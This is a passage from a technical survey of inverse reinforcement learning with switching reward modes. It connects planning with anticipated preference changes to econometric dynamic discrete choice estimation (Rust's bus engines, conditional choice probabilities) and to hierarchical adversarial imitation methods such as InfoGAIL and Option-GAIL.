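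In this example, the equation with anticipation reduces to

Q(s,z,a) = r_z(s,a) + (0.95 × 0.8) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′,z)

which is the equation without anticipation for a demonstrator whose discount factor is 0.76. No choice made while the wish lasts can distinguish the two. An observer who estimates the discount factor from those choices may conclude that the demonstrator cares little about the future, when in fact it expects to want something else by then. The difference matters for prediction, because making the wish last longer would make an anticipating demonstrator more willing to wait but would have no effect on an impatient one. If other modes have value or the wish can return, a lower discount factor usually imitates anticipation only approximately.

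The observer can also estimate persistence from abandoned trips, since a demonstrator with a persistence of 0.8 completes only a third of its five-step trips. If there are several modes and the demonstrator discounts more steeply in the shorter-lived ones, that suggests it anticipates its switches, because ordinary impatience would probably be similar in all modes.

This comparison works only if the form of the reward is restricted. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* reports very similar results with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.7 on a dataset of spontaneous mouse behaviour. Its model for that dataset has a separate reward for every pair of current and next behaviour, such as walking followed by grooming. Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that rewards this flexible can reproduce any soft-optimal policy at any discount factor. The data therefore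 could not show whether the mice expected a mode to last forever or to persist at each step with probability 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74.

Even an analyst who correctly estimates the effective discount factor of 0.76, and infers a reward function from it, may be unable to predict what the demonstrator would do if its wish became permanent. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that, in nearly every environment where episodes have a bounded length, each reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under one discount function and different behaviour under another. The result holds whenever the two discount functions give different relative weights to the next step, as 0.76 and 0.95 do. The theorem allows any reward function, but if the analyst knows that only the goal is rewarded,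 as in the example, the ambiguity disappears.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether people will follow their own best plans, a related problem that economists have studied since. Strotz assumed that the weight on a future pleasure depends on how far away it is. As time passes, the weights shift, so yesterday's best plan may no longer be best today. Strotz showed that the best plan always stays best if people discount at a constant rate, but that it can stop being best under any other pattern of discounting.

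Skalse and Abate give an example with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1+t). Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step after that has a reward of 30. At the outset, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than the 0 from going home. But once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

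The person's behaviour depends on foresight. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, call people sophisticated if they know what their future preferences will be, and naive if they expect their current preferences to stay the same. A naive person buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate also describe a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

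A demonstrator that doesn't anticipate its own switches is naive in the same sense, although its reward function changes, not just its discounting. Strotz noted that the analysis still holds at any given moment for people whose tastes will change, as long as they ignore the coming changes.

A demonstrator with anticipation is not necessarily sophisticated in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense, because the equation with anticipation assumes that it values each future step by the reward it will have then. Sophisticated people also foresee their future choices, but they judge those choices by their current preferences. Suppose the demonstrator in the five-step example can either walk to the goal, and so turn back at any time, or take an equally slow train that it cannot leave:

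| Demonstrator | Value of walking | Value of the train |
|---|---|---|
| Does not foresee the change | 0.77R | 0.77R |
| Foresees it and judges by its later wishes | 0.25R | 0.25R |
| Foresees it and judges by its current wish | 0.25R | 0.77R |

Only the demonstrator in the last row would pay extra for the train, because the train prevents it from changing its mind. If the demonstrator in the middle row had something else to do after losing the wish, it would pay extra to walk.

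Strotz discussed how people pay to restrict their future choices. He chose to receive his own academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he lost interest on the money. But people also pay to keep their options open when they are uncertain about their future tastes, and Strotz thought this uncertainty was why they do not commit themselves more often.

O'Donoghue and Rabin treat the use of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence of sophistication, because a naive person would see no need for such restrictions. They also see naivety in people who repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting they will have the willpower tomorrow. They think people have elements of both sophistication and naivety, so a switching model that assumes either full anticipation or none is likely to be wrong about many people.

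### Inferring rewards from people who give in to temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred rewards using models of naive and sophisticated agents. Both agents discount a reward d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly they discount, and choose actions with the soft-optimal rule. When a naive agent predicts its own choice at a later step, it assumes that it will still discount rewards by their distance from the present. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will discount them by their distance from that later step, which is what both agents actually do.

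In their main example, a person takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have had little reason to choose that shop, because another branch was closer to the starting point. A naive agent would behave this way if it preferred the café but couldn't resist a doughnut at close range. A sophisticated agent with similar preferences would take a longer route that avoids the shop.

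A switching model would explain the first route by a change of reward near the doughnut shop, whereas Evans and colleagues explain it with one fixed reward and inconsistent discounting. The detour is harder to explain with a switching model in which the demonstrator doesn't foresee its switches. Neither wanting the café nor wanting a doughnut justifies the longer walk, so the model has to treat the detour as noise or add another mode, such as a liking for long walks.

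Evans and colleagues' algorithm computes the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting, noise and foresight, given the observed routes. In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and took the detour to the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the detour to noise.

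When the researchers showed 50 people the same three routes, 54% (±7 percentage points) thought the agent preferred the café, which is close to the algorithm's answer but also to an even split. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent choose the café twice gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In a different group that knew nothing about the agent's earlier choices or beliefs, explanations based on preferences or false beliefs scored higher than temptation, as they did in the model. These experiments show that people find the algorithm's inferences natural, but they can't test whether the inferences are correct because the agents were invented.

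### Behaviour that would reveal anticipation

The clearest sign of anticipation is preparation for a mode that has not started yet. For example, a driver who has just eaten may pack a lunch, and a mouse that isn't thirsty may explore near the water port. Without anticipation, neither has a reason to do this unless the current mode rewards packing or exploring itself.

That exception is a problem for flexible rewards. In the mouse maze, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* finds that even in explore mode, reaching the water port from elsewhere has a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mice may have been anticipating thirst, but they may also have found the port interesting, or the model may have wrongly assigned some steps taken while thirsty to explore mode.

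Moving the water port would help separate these explanations. If exploring mice anticipate thirst, they should start to favour the area around the new location once they know where it is. If they explore without thinking about water, the move should affect their routes only when they are thirsty. A similar experiment could make a future mode more likely without changing the current one, for instance by telling a driver that the next rest stop has closed and lunch will be late. A policy without anticipation does not depend on the mode transition probabilities, so it would stay the same.

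Such effects may be small. Suppose an exploring mouse finds two corridors equally interesting, but one ends one step from the water and the other six steps away. Water is worth 5 to a thirsty mouse, γ is 0.95 and σ is 1. If thirst has a 10% chance of starting when the mouse reaches the end of the corridor, and the corridors are otherwise equivalent, the closer corridor's advantage is 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 × (0.95 − 0.95^6), or about 0.10. The mouse would then choose it 52.5% of the time. A standard test would need about 3,000 such choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from an even split.

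## Estimating choice models with a hidden state that changes

Economists have fitted models with anticipation to real decisions since the 1980s. The standard example is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which modelled how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. The data covered 104 buses monthly for ten years.

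Each month, Zurcher either keeps a bus's engine or replaces it. Keeping an engine costs more as its mileage rises, while replacing it costs a fixed amount c_0 and resets the mileage to zero. If mileage were all that mattered, Zurcher would replace every engine once it passed some cutoff. Shum points out in *Lecture notes* that a cutoff cannot explain why Zurcher would replace one engine at 20,000 miles and keep another with the same mileage. Rust accounts for such differences with taste shocks.

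To estimate the costs, Rust's nested fixed point algorithm picks trial values, solves the Bellman equation for them and computes the likelihood of Zurcher's decisions. It then adjusts the values to raise the likelihood and solves the equation again. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) replicated Rust's twelve sets of estimates, with modest differences due to data processing. It also repeated Rust's six main tests of whether Zurcher looked ahead at all.

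Rust's model assumes that the taste shocks are independent from month to month. Aguirregabiria and Mira list a second assumption in the model, that this month's shocks do not affect next month's mileage. A faulty engine could violate both, because the fault is still there a month later and may keep the bus off the road.

### What an unseen fault does to the estimates

Suppose half of all new engines are sound and half are troublesome, and the manager can tell which is which but the analyst can't. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the manager considers only current costs. The log-odds of replacing an engine are x + z − 3, where x is mileage, z is +1 for a troublesome engine and −1 for a sound one, and 3 is the replacement cost.

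At x = 1, the manager replaces 27% of the troublesome engines and 5% of the sound ones, or 15.8% overall. Troublesome engines therefore make up only 43% of those that reach x = 2. There the manager replaces 50% of the troublesome engines and 12% of the sound ones, or 28.5% overall. Suppose an analyst leaves out z and fits log-odds of c_x x − c_0 to the two overall rates. The estimated mileage cost c_x is then 0.75 instead of 1, and the estimated replacement cost c_0 is 2.42 instead of 3.

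If z were drawn afresh at each mileage, the estimates would be 0.87 and 2.54. Some of the error would remain because averaging over two kinds of engine flattens the relationship between mileage and replacement. Persistence increases the error because troublesome engines are replaced early. The engines that reach high mileage are therefore better than average, which makes mileage look less costly than it is.

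Blevins (2011), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for Estimating Dynamic Microeconomic Models*, found the same pattern with a manager who plans ahead. Blevins simulated 100 buses for 100 months. Each engine's hidden condition carried over from month to month with a coefficient of 0.8 and affected both the cost of running the bus and how far it was driven. Over 25 simulated datasets, a model without the hidden condition gave an average replacement cost of 5.34 (the true value was 7) and a mileage cost of 0.57 (the true value was 1), in units of the taste shocks. The model therefore overestimated the cost of replacement relative to the cost of mileage by about a third, and predictions of how a cheaper engine would change the replacement schedule depend on that ratio.

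Leaving out the hidden factor did much less harm in Rust's real data. Blevins fitted the model to 37 of the buses over 117 months and found that the factor carried over from month to month with a coefficient of 0.986, which means it takes about four years to fade by half. It affected how far a bus was driven but had no measurable effect on costs, and the estimated replacement cost moved only from 8.53 to 8.76. A factor that fades this slowly is hard to distinguish from a lasting difference between buses, such as their routes.

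### Getting future values from choice frequencies

With a hidden state, Rust's algorithm requires more computation, because it has to solve the Bellman equation over every combination of mileage and hidden state for every trial value of the costs. In *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Arcidiacono and Miller (2011) avoid solving the equation during estimation by building on a result that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993.

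A conditional choice probability p(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, which the analyst can estimate from how often people choose a there. With logit choice and σ = 1, log p(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so

V(s) = Q(s,a) − log p(a|s)

for any action a. (Kalweit and colleagues start from the same relation in inverse Q-learning.) If we take a to be replacement, Q(s,a) is the same at every mileage, because the old engine's mileage no longer matters once it is gone. The term therefore cancels when we compare two states. An engine that Zurcher would replace next month with probability 2% is worth log(0.10/0.02), or 1.61, more than one that he would replace with probability 10%.

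Suppose Zurcher keeps 90% of engines at some mileage. If he keeps one, he will replace it next month with probability 10%, and if he installs a new one, he will replace that next month with probability 2%. With γ = 0.95, keeping the engine lowers future value by 0.95 × log(0.10/0.02) = 1.53 relative to replacing it. The log-odds of keeping it are log 9 = 2.20, so the replacement cost must exceed this month's running cost by 2.20 + 1.53 = 3.73. The analyst gets this figure without solving a dynamic program. Repeating the calculation at other mileages separates the replacement cost from the running cost, and an ordinary logit regression can do this in one step.

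A hidden state z adds one more average. If c(s,z) is the monthly running cost and z changes independently of Zurcher's decisions, then

Q(s,z,keep) − Q(s,z,replace) = c_0 − c(s,z) − γ Σ_z′ P(z′|z) Σ_s′ [P(s′|s,keep) − P(s′|s,replace)] log p(replace|s′,z′)

The sum over z′ is the same as in the Bellman equation with anticipation, so this demonstrator foresees its own switches. Because the hidden state z is inside the payoff function, it can change how much a person values consumption when deciding whether to retire, just as a reward mode can. Aguirregabiria and Mira note that additive taste shocks cannot do this.

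### One round of the algorithm

The formula needs choice probabilities for each hidden state, which can't be computed by counting choices because the state is unobserved. Arcidiacono and Miller therefore use expectation-maximization to estimate these probabilities together with the rest of the model. They describe each round of the algorithm in four steps in an earlier draft, *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2007). They take the starting values from a model without a hidden state and perturb them slightly so that the hidden states don't start out identical.

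The first step computes the posterior over hidden states for every person and period, as the forward-backward algorithm does in a switching reward model.

The second step updates the starting and transition probabilities with the same formulas as hierarchical inverse Q-learning, pooling everyone in the data.

The third step updates the payoffs while holding the posteriors and the current choice probabilities fixed. The future terms are then known numbers, so the update is a logit regression in which each observation appears once for every hidden state, weighted by that state's posterior probability.

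The fourth step updates the choice probabilities, using either the logit formula with the new payoffs or weighted frequencies from the data. To illustrate the weighted frequencies, suppose two buses have the same mileage, with posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of having a poor engine, and Zurcher replaces only the first bus's engine. The estimated replacement probability is then 0.9/1.1, or 82%, for a poor engine and 0.1/0.9, or 11%, for a good one.

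If the hidden state is a fixed type, each person has one posterior for the whole record, and the rest of the round stays the same. Previous estimators of this kind had mostly handled only fixed types, because a changing state seemed to require too much computation.

The method is faster but gives up some guarantees. The fourth step changes the formula for the likelihood, so a round can lower the likelihood, as it can in hierarchical inverse Q-learning. The rounds may also settle on any of several different estimates. The *Supplement to "Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models"* (2011) proves that the estimates converge to the true values as the amount of data grows if the analyst picks the solution with the highest likelihood, so restarts are as important here as in the switching reward models.

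### Finite dependence

The values cancel in the engine example because replacing the engine makes its earlier state irrelevant. Arcidiacono and Miller call the general property finite dependence. It holds if, whichever action a person takes now, some sequence of later choices leads to the same state after a fixed number of periods. The values beyond that point cancel, leaving only the payoffs and choice probabilities along the way. The sequences can be ones the person is unlikely to follow, because the −log p terms correct for choices that are not the best.

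Replacing the engine erases the difference in one period. So does any action that ends the problem, such as dropping out of school or closing a firm. The difference takes longer to erase when a woman decides whether to work, if her wage depends on her total experience and on whether she worked last year. After three years, she has one more year of experience and did not work in the last year, whether she worked only in the first year or only in the second.

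The mouse maze has this property too. From a fork, a mouse can go left or right and be back at the fork after two steps. An analyst could therefore avoid solving the Bellman equation when fitting a model of a mouse that foresees its own thirst, provided the mouse's actions don't affect when it is thirsty. The comparison between the two trips fails next to the water port, because one of them can include a drink.

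Arcidiacono and Miller (2019) divide the estimators based on choice probabilities into those that use finite dependence and those that don't. *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Adusumilli and Eckardt, 2019) is in the second group and borrows from reinforcement learning. Its method splits the future value into a sum of discounted payoff features and a sum of discounted taste shocks, and approximates each as a weighted combination of known functions. It finds the weights by solving a small set of linear equations based on pairs of consecutive observations, so it doesn't need the state transition probabilities. The version with unobserved differences covers only types that stay fixed over time.

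### Simulated teenagers and simulated markets

Arcidiacono and Miller's 2007 draft tests the fixed-type case on 5,000 simulated teenagers over five periods. In each period, a teenager drops out, stays in school and uses drugs, or stays in school without using them. Seventy per cent belong to a type that likes drugs. Teenagers learn their type only by trying drugs, and the analyst never sees it. In this model, a teenager who tries drugs once and then stops has learned what their tastes are, although it may look as if their tastes have changed.

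Over 500 simulated datasets, solving the full model gave an average estimate of 2.00 (standard error 0.074) for the high type's drug-use coefficient, whose true value was 2. Computing future values from choice probabilities gave 1.99 (0.087) when the algorithm updated the probabilities from the logit formula, and 2.00 (0.099) when it used weighted frequencies. The estimated discount factor was a little low, at 0.891 and 0.884 instead of 0.9.

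The second test has a hidden state that changes. Up to two firms operate in each of 3,000 markets, and the analyst watches every market for five periods. The hidden state is demand, which is either low or high and which the firms know but the analyst doesn't. Low demand persists with probability 0.8 and high demand with probability 0.7. Over 100 datasets, the average estimates of these probabilities were 0.799 and 0.702, with standard errors of 0.028 and 0.040.

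In the simulated markets, one competing firm lowers the price by 0.30 and two lower it by 0.70, compared with none. An ordinary regression that ignores the hidden demand underestimates these effects as 0.18 and 0.41, because high demand raises prices and also attracts firms. Arcidiacono and Miller's algorithm estimates them as 0.299 and 0.702.

These results are encouraging, but the analyst in this test also sees prices, which depend directly on demand. A record of a mouse's turns has no such second signal of its thirst. Both tests use data generated by the model the algorithm assumes, so they show it works when its assumptions hold.

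The price data make a two-stage version possible. The first stage estimates the hidden state from prices and weighted choice frequencies, without modelling how firms plan, and the second estimates the payoffs. The two-stage version recovered the persistence of high demand just as well (0.702, with a standard error of 0.028). Because the first stage doesn't assume finite dependence or anything about what firms foresee, a mistake about either cannot distort the inferred states.

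The hidden state's starting probabilities matter when the record is short, though they hardly matter for a mouse watched for seven hours. The simulated buses in the published paper run for 30 periods, but the analyst sees only the last 20. A bus that already has high mileage when the record begins probably has a good engine, since the manager would otherwise have replaced it. Arcidiacono and Miller therefore let the starting probabilities depend on the first observed mileage. They also replace raw choice frequencies with a flexible logit with up to 36 parameters, since many combinations of mileage, time and engine type occur too rarely to give reliable frequencies. Without this smoothing, an action that never occurs in some state would have an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm is infinite.

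### Solving or simulating the full model

Arcidiacono and Miller's hidden state takes a few discrete values, but an engine's condition or a patent's profitability can vary continuously. Blevins describes how Ariel Pakes handled a continuous state in a 1986 model of owners deciding whether to keep paying to renew their patents. For each trial value of the parameters, the method simulates many paths of the hidden returns and compares the simulated renewals with the real ones. Blevins considers this inefficient because the paths are simulated without using each owner's actual decisions.

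Blevins's own method, a particle filter, uses that information. It keeps a collection of guesses, called particles, about an engine's current condition. Each month it moves every particle forward at random according to the assumed dynamics, gives more weight to those that fit the observed mileage and decision, and draws a new collection in proportion to the weights. This is roughly a forward pass for a continuous state instead of a discrete one.

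With 100 particles, the estimates of the replacement cost in the simulations averaged 6.89, close to the true 7. Blevins calls the results nearly as good as those from data in which the engine's condition is visible. That is true of the averages, but the estimates varied three times as much between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.91 compared with 0.30 when the condition is visible. The method also has to solve the dynamic program again for each trial value of the parameters.

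Andriy Norets proposed a Bayesian method in 2009. According to Blevins, it extends an algorithm that solves the dynamic program and estimates the parameters at the same time, and it uses Gibbs sampling to allow hidden variables that are correlated over time. Michini and How also use Gibbs sampling, to assign steps to subgoals, but in Norets's model the demonstrator takes the hidden variable into account when planning.

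In Benjamin Connault's "hidden Rust models", all variables are discrete. The analyst solves the dynamic program exactly over the observed and hidden states, then uses the forward pass to sum over the hidden sequences. Of the econometric models, these are the most similar to a switching reward model in which the demonstrator anticipates the switches. Estimating them requires neither finite dependence nor simulation, but it is practical only when there are few enough combined states to solve the program many times.

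### Switching without planning

Some applications leave out planning. Netzer, Lattin and Srinivasan (2008), in *A Hidden Markov Model of Customer Relationship Dynamics*, studied donations by a university's alumni. In their model, each person moves among three hidden states of their relationship with the university, and the probability of donating depends on the state. Contacts such as reunions can change the probability of moving to another state. The model covers both switching within a person and fixed differences between people.

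This is enough for a university that wants to know whether reunions lead to later donations. But it contains no reward function or discount factor, so it cannot predict how alumni would respond to news that donations will stop being tax-deductible next year. Their response depends on whether they would donate earlier to get the deduction, and predicting that requires a model of planning.

### The same steps in both fields

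Switching reward inference and Arcidiacono and Miller's estimator have most of their machinery in common:

| Step | Switching reward inference | Arcidiacono and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Forward-backward pass over each trajectory | The same posterior, for each person |
| Transitions | Expected switches divided by expected steps in the mode, sometimes separately for each place | The same ratio, pooled over everyone |
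| Choice probabilities | Nguyen and colleagues solve for each mode's policy; hierarchical inverse Q-learning uses weighted action frequencies | Weighted frequencies or the previous round's logit formula |
| Payoffs | Gradient ascent or inverse action-value iteration | Logit regression with future values taken from choice probabilities |
| Expected future | The current mode lasts forever | The hidden state may change |

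The differences come largely from the data. The market simulation has 3,000 records of four transitions each, or 12,000 in total, about as many as one mouse makes in a night. But pooling them requires every market to follow the same transition probabilities. If some markets always had high demand, the estimated persistence would be too high for the rest. One long record avoids this problem but provides no information about other mice. Similarly, Arcidiacono and Miller's method estimates how hidden states are distributed in a large population. For a few individuals observed for a long time, they consider a rival method better suited, which uses clustering to identify each individual's type.

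Economists usually want the payoffs so they can predict the effects of new policies. Once a policy changes future values, the analyst can't infer them from choice frequencies collected beforehand and has to solve the full model after all, though only once for each policy rather than once for each trial value of the parameters. The analyst must also assume that the payoffs and the hidden state's dynamics will stay the same under the new policy. A switching reward model that only has to label a mouse's behaviour requires neither this solution nor this assumption.

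### Work from 2025 and 2026

Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, speed up the estimation of models with fixed types. Sequential algorithms for these models must solve a set of equations for every type in every round, and theirs stops the solver after a few iterations. When payoffs are linear in the parameters, two versions of their method give exactly the same final estimates however early the solver stops. In their simulations, stopping early cut running time by up to 26% for single decision-makers and 58% for games.

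They then fitted models with up to ten types of household to data on cola purchases. Fitting a ten-type model took under five minutes on average. A model without types understated households' response to price by up to 85%, and the harm to them from a soda tax, measured by the money needed to compensate them, by up to 90%. A household's type is fixed, so if households go through phases of drinking more cola, the model can only treat the phases as lasting differences between households or as noise.

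Gilch, Lanz and colleagues (2025), in *Small Data*, developed a likelihood method for a persistent state that the analyst sees only occasionally. A study of switching goals could collect such data by asking people now and then what they are trying to do, which would identify the mode at those moments.

All these methods assume a particular rule for how the hidden state changes. Chen (2025), in *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, calculates how much a conclusion could change if that rule were wrong. Chen starts from a reference process, usually one in which the next hidden value is a fraction of the current one plus normally distributed noise, and considers other processes within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. Among those that still fit the chosen features of the data and the model's equations, Chen looks for the highest and lowest values of the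 quantity of interest, then increases the allowed divergence until these bounds stop changing.

In a model of new-car purchases in Britain, France and Germany, changing the assumed dynamics moved the estimated response of demand to price by at most 15%. The estimated benefit to consumers of an extra $3,000 subsidy for electric cars could move by about 25% in Britain and France and by 103% in Germany. Even the lowest estimate for Germany was a gain of $309 million, so the sign of the effect did not depend on the assumed dynamics.

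Chen also studied New York taxi drivers, who decide when to stop work while a hidden market-wide shock affects the supply of taxis. The estimated response of working time to pay (the Frisch elasticity) could change by up to 77% for weekday drivers and 43% for weekend drivers. Even these bounds apply only if the shock's next value depends on just its current value and perhaps the time, which excludes shocks that become more likely to end the longer they have lasted.

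## Adversarial imitation with sub-policies that switch within a trajectory

Most of the methods so far work with a list of states, such as the forks in a maze. A simulated one-legged hopping robot has a state of 11 continuous numbers, so an analyst can't list its states or count its actions in each one. Adversarial imitation learning can handle such states. It uses trial and error in a simulator to train a policy to behave like the demonstrator, and some versions also recover a reward function. Several versions divide the policy into sub-policies that switch within a trajectory, much as reward modes do.

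### Training a policy to fool a discriminator

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two neural networks against each other. One is the policy π. The other is a discriminator D(s,a), which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the demonstrator. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, write the objective as

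min_π max_D E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

Here E_π averages over the learner's behaviour, E_E averages over the demonstrations, and λH(π) is an entropy bonus. In each round, the learner acts in the simulator, the discriminator gets better at separating the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the policy takes a reinforcement learning step with −log D(s,a) as its reward.

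The best possible discriminator outputs D, the learner's share of all visits to a pair. If the learner visits a pair three times as often as the demonstrator does, D is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. If the learner visits it a third as often, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39, so the learner shifts towards pairs it visits too rarely. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5 everywhere and every action earns the same reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward function.

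Matching these visits is not enough when the demonstrator switches. The visit frequencies determine a single policy, which takes each action in each state at the demonstrator's average rate. A learner that matched the mouse's visits perfectly would still almost never make a round trip to the water without a mistake. Li and colleagues saw a similar blend of behaviours in a driving simulator, where the human demonstrator passed another car sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The driver trained with GAIL passed on the right and then swerved left.

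### One code for a whole trajectory

InfoGAIL gives the policy an extra input, a code c. The algorithm draws the code from a known distribution before each trajectory and holds it fixed to the end. GAIL's objective alone would allow the policy to ignore the code, so Li and colleagues add a bonus for the mutual information between the code and the trajectory x, which is the amount by which seeing x reduces uncertainty about c. A third network, Q, learns to guess the code and provides a lower bound on this quantity:

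E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c) ≤ I(c;x)

Each round draws new codes, runs a trajectory with each, then updates the discriminator, Q and the policy in turn. In practice, Q takes one state-action pair at a time as input, because processing whole trajectories of camera images would require too much computation.

Trained on 80 unlabelled demonstrations of passing, Q assigned 81.9% of the state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for ordinary clustering and 90.8% for an image classifier trained on the correct labels. In another test, InfoGAIL drove an average distance of 1,227 before crashing, while GAIL averaged 914 and the human 1,204. Li and colleagues ran that test without a latent code, so the gain over GAIL came from other changes, such as an added reward for speed.

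A code that stays fixed within a trajectory works like a type. Li and colleagues note that the variation may come from different people or from one person who decides differently on different occasions. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' clustering has the same ambiguity. Islam describes a similar method by Karol Hausman and colleagues as dividing demonstrations into skills. But Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2018) object in *Directed-Info GAIL* that both methods need a separate demonstration of each sub-task.

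### Directed information and codes that change

Sharma and colleagues replace the single code with a sequence c_1, c_2 and so on. The mutual information between the codes and the trajectory is then

I(x;c) = Σ_t [H(c_t|c_{1:t−1}) − H(c_t|c_{1:t−1}, x)]

Each bracketed term measures how much the trajectory reveals about the next code when the earlier codes are known. But x includes the steps after t, which a robot has not yet observed when it chooses its next code. Those steps are available to an analyst labelling a finished record, and the forward-backward algorithm uses them.

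Sharma and colleagues therefore use directed information, which conditions only on the trajectory so far:

I(x→c) = Σ_t [H(c_t|c_{1:t−1}) − H(c_t|c_{1:t−1}, x_{1:t})]

Here x_{1:t} ends with the state at step t and excludes the action taken there. A network q(c_t|c_{1:t−1}, x_{1:t}) again provides a lower bound. Because this network needs no future steps, the robot can also use it as its switching rule.

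This objective favours switches that follow visible events. Suppose a mouse's thirst has a 10% chance of ending at each step, which gives 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If thirst ends when the mouse reaches the port, seeing the mouse there removes all of that uncertainty. If thirst ends at random, the mouse's location removes none of it, and the directed information is zero even though the mouse's later turns would reveal the change. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning assumes that modes switch at random in this way.

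Training has two stages. In the first, an encoder picks c_t from s_t and c_{t−1}, and a decoder predicts the action from s_t and c_t. The two learn together to reproduce the demonstrated actions. In the second stage, Sharma and colleagues freeze the encoder and train the policy as in GAIL, with the directed-information bound as a bonus.

In one test, the demonstrator drew a circle clockwise and then retraced it counterclockwise, so the demonstrations contained two opposite directions at every point. The method learned one code for each direction. When Sharma and colleagues reversed the order of the codes, the learner drew the circles in the opposite order, which no demonstration had shown. In a harder task, a robot had to pick up an object and move it, but neither this method nor GAIL could grasp it. After a penalty was added for departing from the demonstrated actions, the average return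 was −9.5 with codes and −12.1 without them.

### Matching options as well as actions

Other methods build on options, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced to reinforcement learning in 1999. An option is a sub-policy π_o(a|s) with a stopping rule β_o(s), the probability that it ends in state s. When it ends, a high-level policy π_O(o|s) picks the next one. Jing, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, combine stopping and picking into one rule, in which o′ is the previous option:

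π_H(o|s,o′) = β_{o′}(s) π_O(o|s) + (1 − β_{o′}(s)) · 1[o = o′]

If the current option stops with probability 0.2 and the high-level policy then picks a certain other option with probability 0.7, the chance of switching to that option is 0.14. Nguyen and colleagues' switching probabilities τ_ij(s) have the same form, with modes in place of options. Unlike a mode, an option doesn't need a reward function to explain its actions.

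Jing and colleagues' method, Option-GAIL, compares how often each combination of state, action, option and previous option occurs. They proved that these frequencies correspond to exactly one pair of high-level and low-level policies, whereas the frequencies of states and actions alone could come from many such pairs. The objective is the same as GAIL's, except that the discriminator becomes D(s,a,o,o′).

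The demonstrations do not record options, so each round begins by inferring them with the Viterbi algorithm from the learner's current policies. The discriminator and both levels of policy then train on the labelled demonstrations. Jing and colleagues proved that the mismatch never increases if the algorithm samples from the posterior over options and every training step reduces the mismatch. The proof doesn't cover their program because it uses the most likely option sequence instead of sampling.

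The uniqueness result also takes the labels as given. Since the learner's own policies produce the labels, a perfect match shows only that those policies are consistent with their own labelling of the demonstrations. The demonstrator may have used other options or none. *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM* (Zhang and Paschalidis, 2020) gives a stronger result for a method that has no discriminator and instead fits options to the demonstrated actions by expectation-maximization. If the demonstrator uses options of the assumed form, then under some regularity conditions the estimates are close to the true parameters with high probability.

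Jing and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks with distinct stages:

| Method | Pushing a box aside to enter a room | Closing a microwave door |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 54.8 | 39.1 |
| Options in the policy but not in the discriminator | 20.5 | 57.0 |
| Options fitted by expectation-maximization | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Option-GAIL | 95.0 | 100.7 |
| Demonstrator | 116.6 | 149.7 |

Adding options to the policy alone worsened performance on the box task, so the discriminator needs them as input too. Fitting options without a discriminator did nearly as well as Option-GAIL on the box task, which had 50,000 steps of demonstration. Jing and colleagues suspect this simpler method needs more data. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, a 2025 successor, builds on the same option matching to imitate teams.

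### Rewards for each option

To get a usable reward, Fu and colleagues fix the form of the discriminator in a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL):

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

When the learner matches the demonstrator, f(s,a) equals log π(a|s). Of the many rewards in Cao and colleagues' theorem, this is the one under which every state has a value of zero.

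Henderson, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *OptionGAN*, give each option ω its own reward r_ω(s) as well as its own policy. A gating network π_Ω(ω|s) combines them:

R(s) = Σ_ω π_Ω(ω|s) r_ω(s)

π(a|s) = Σ_ω π_Ω(ω|s) π_ω(a|s)

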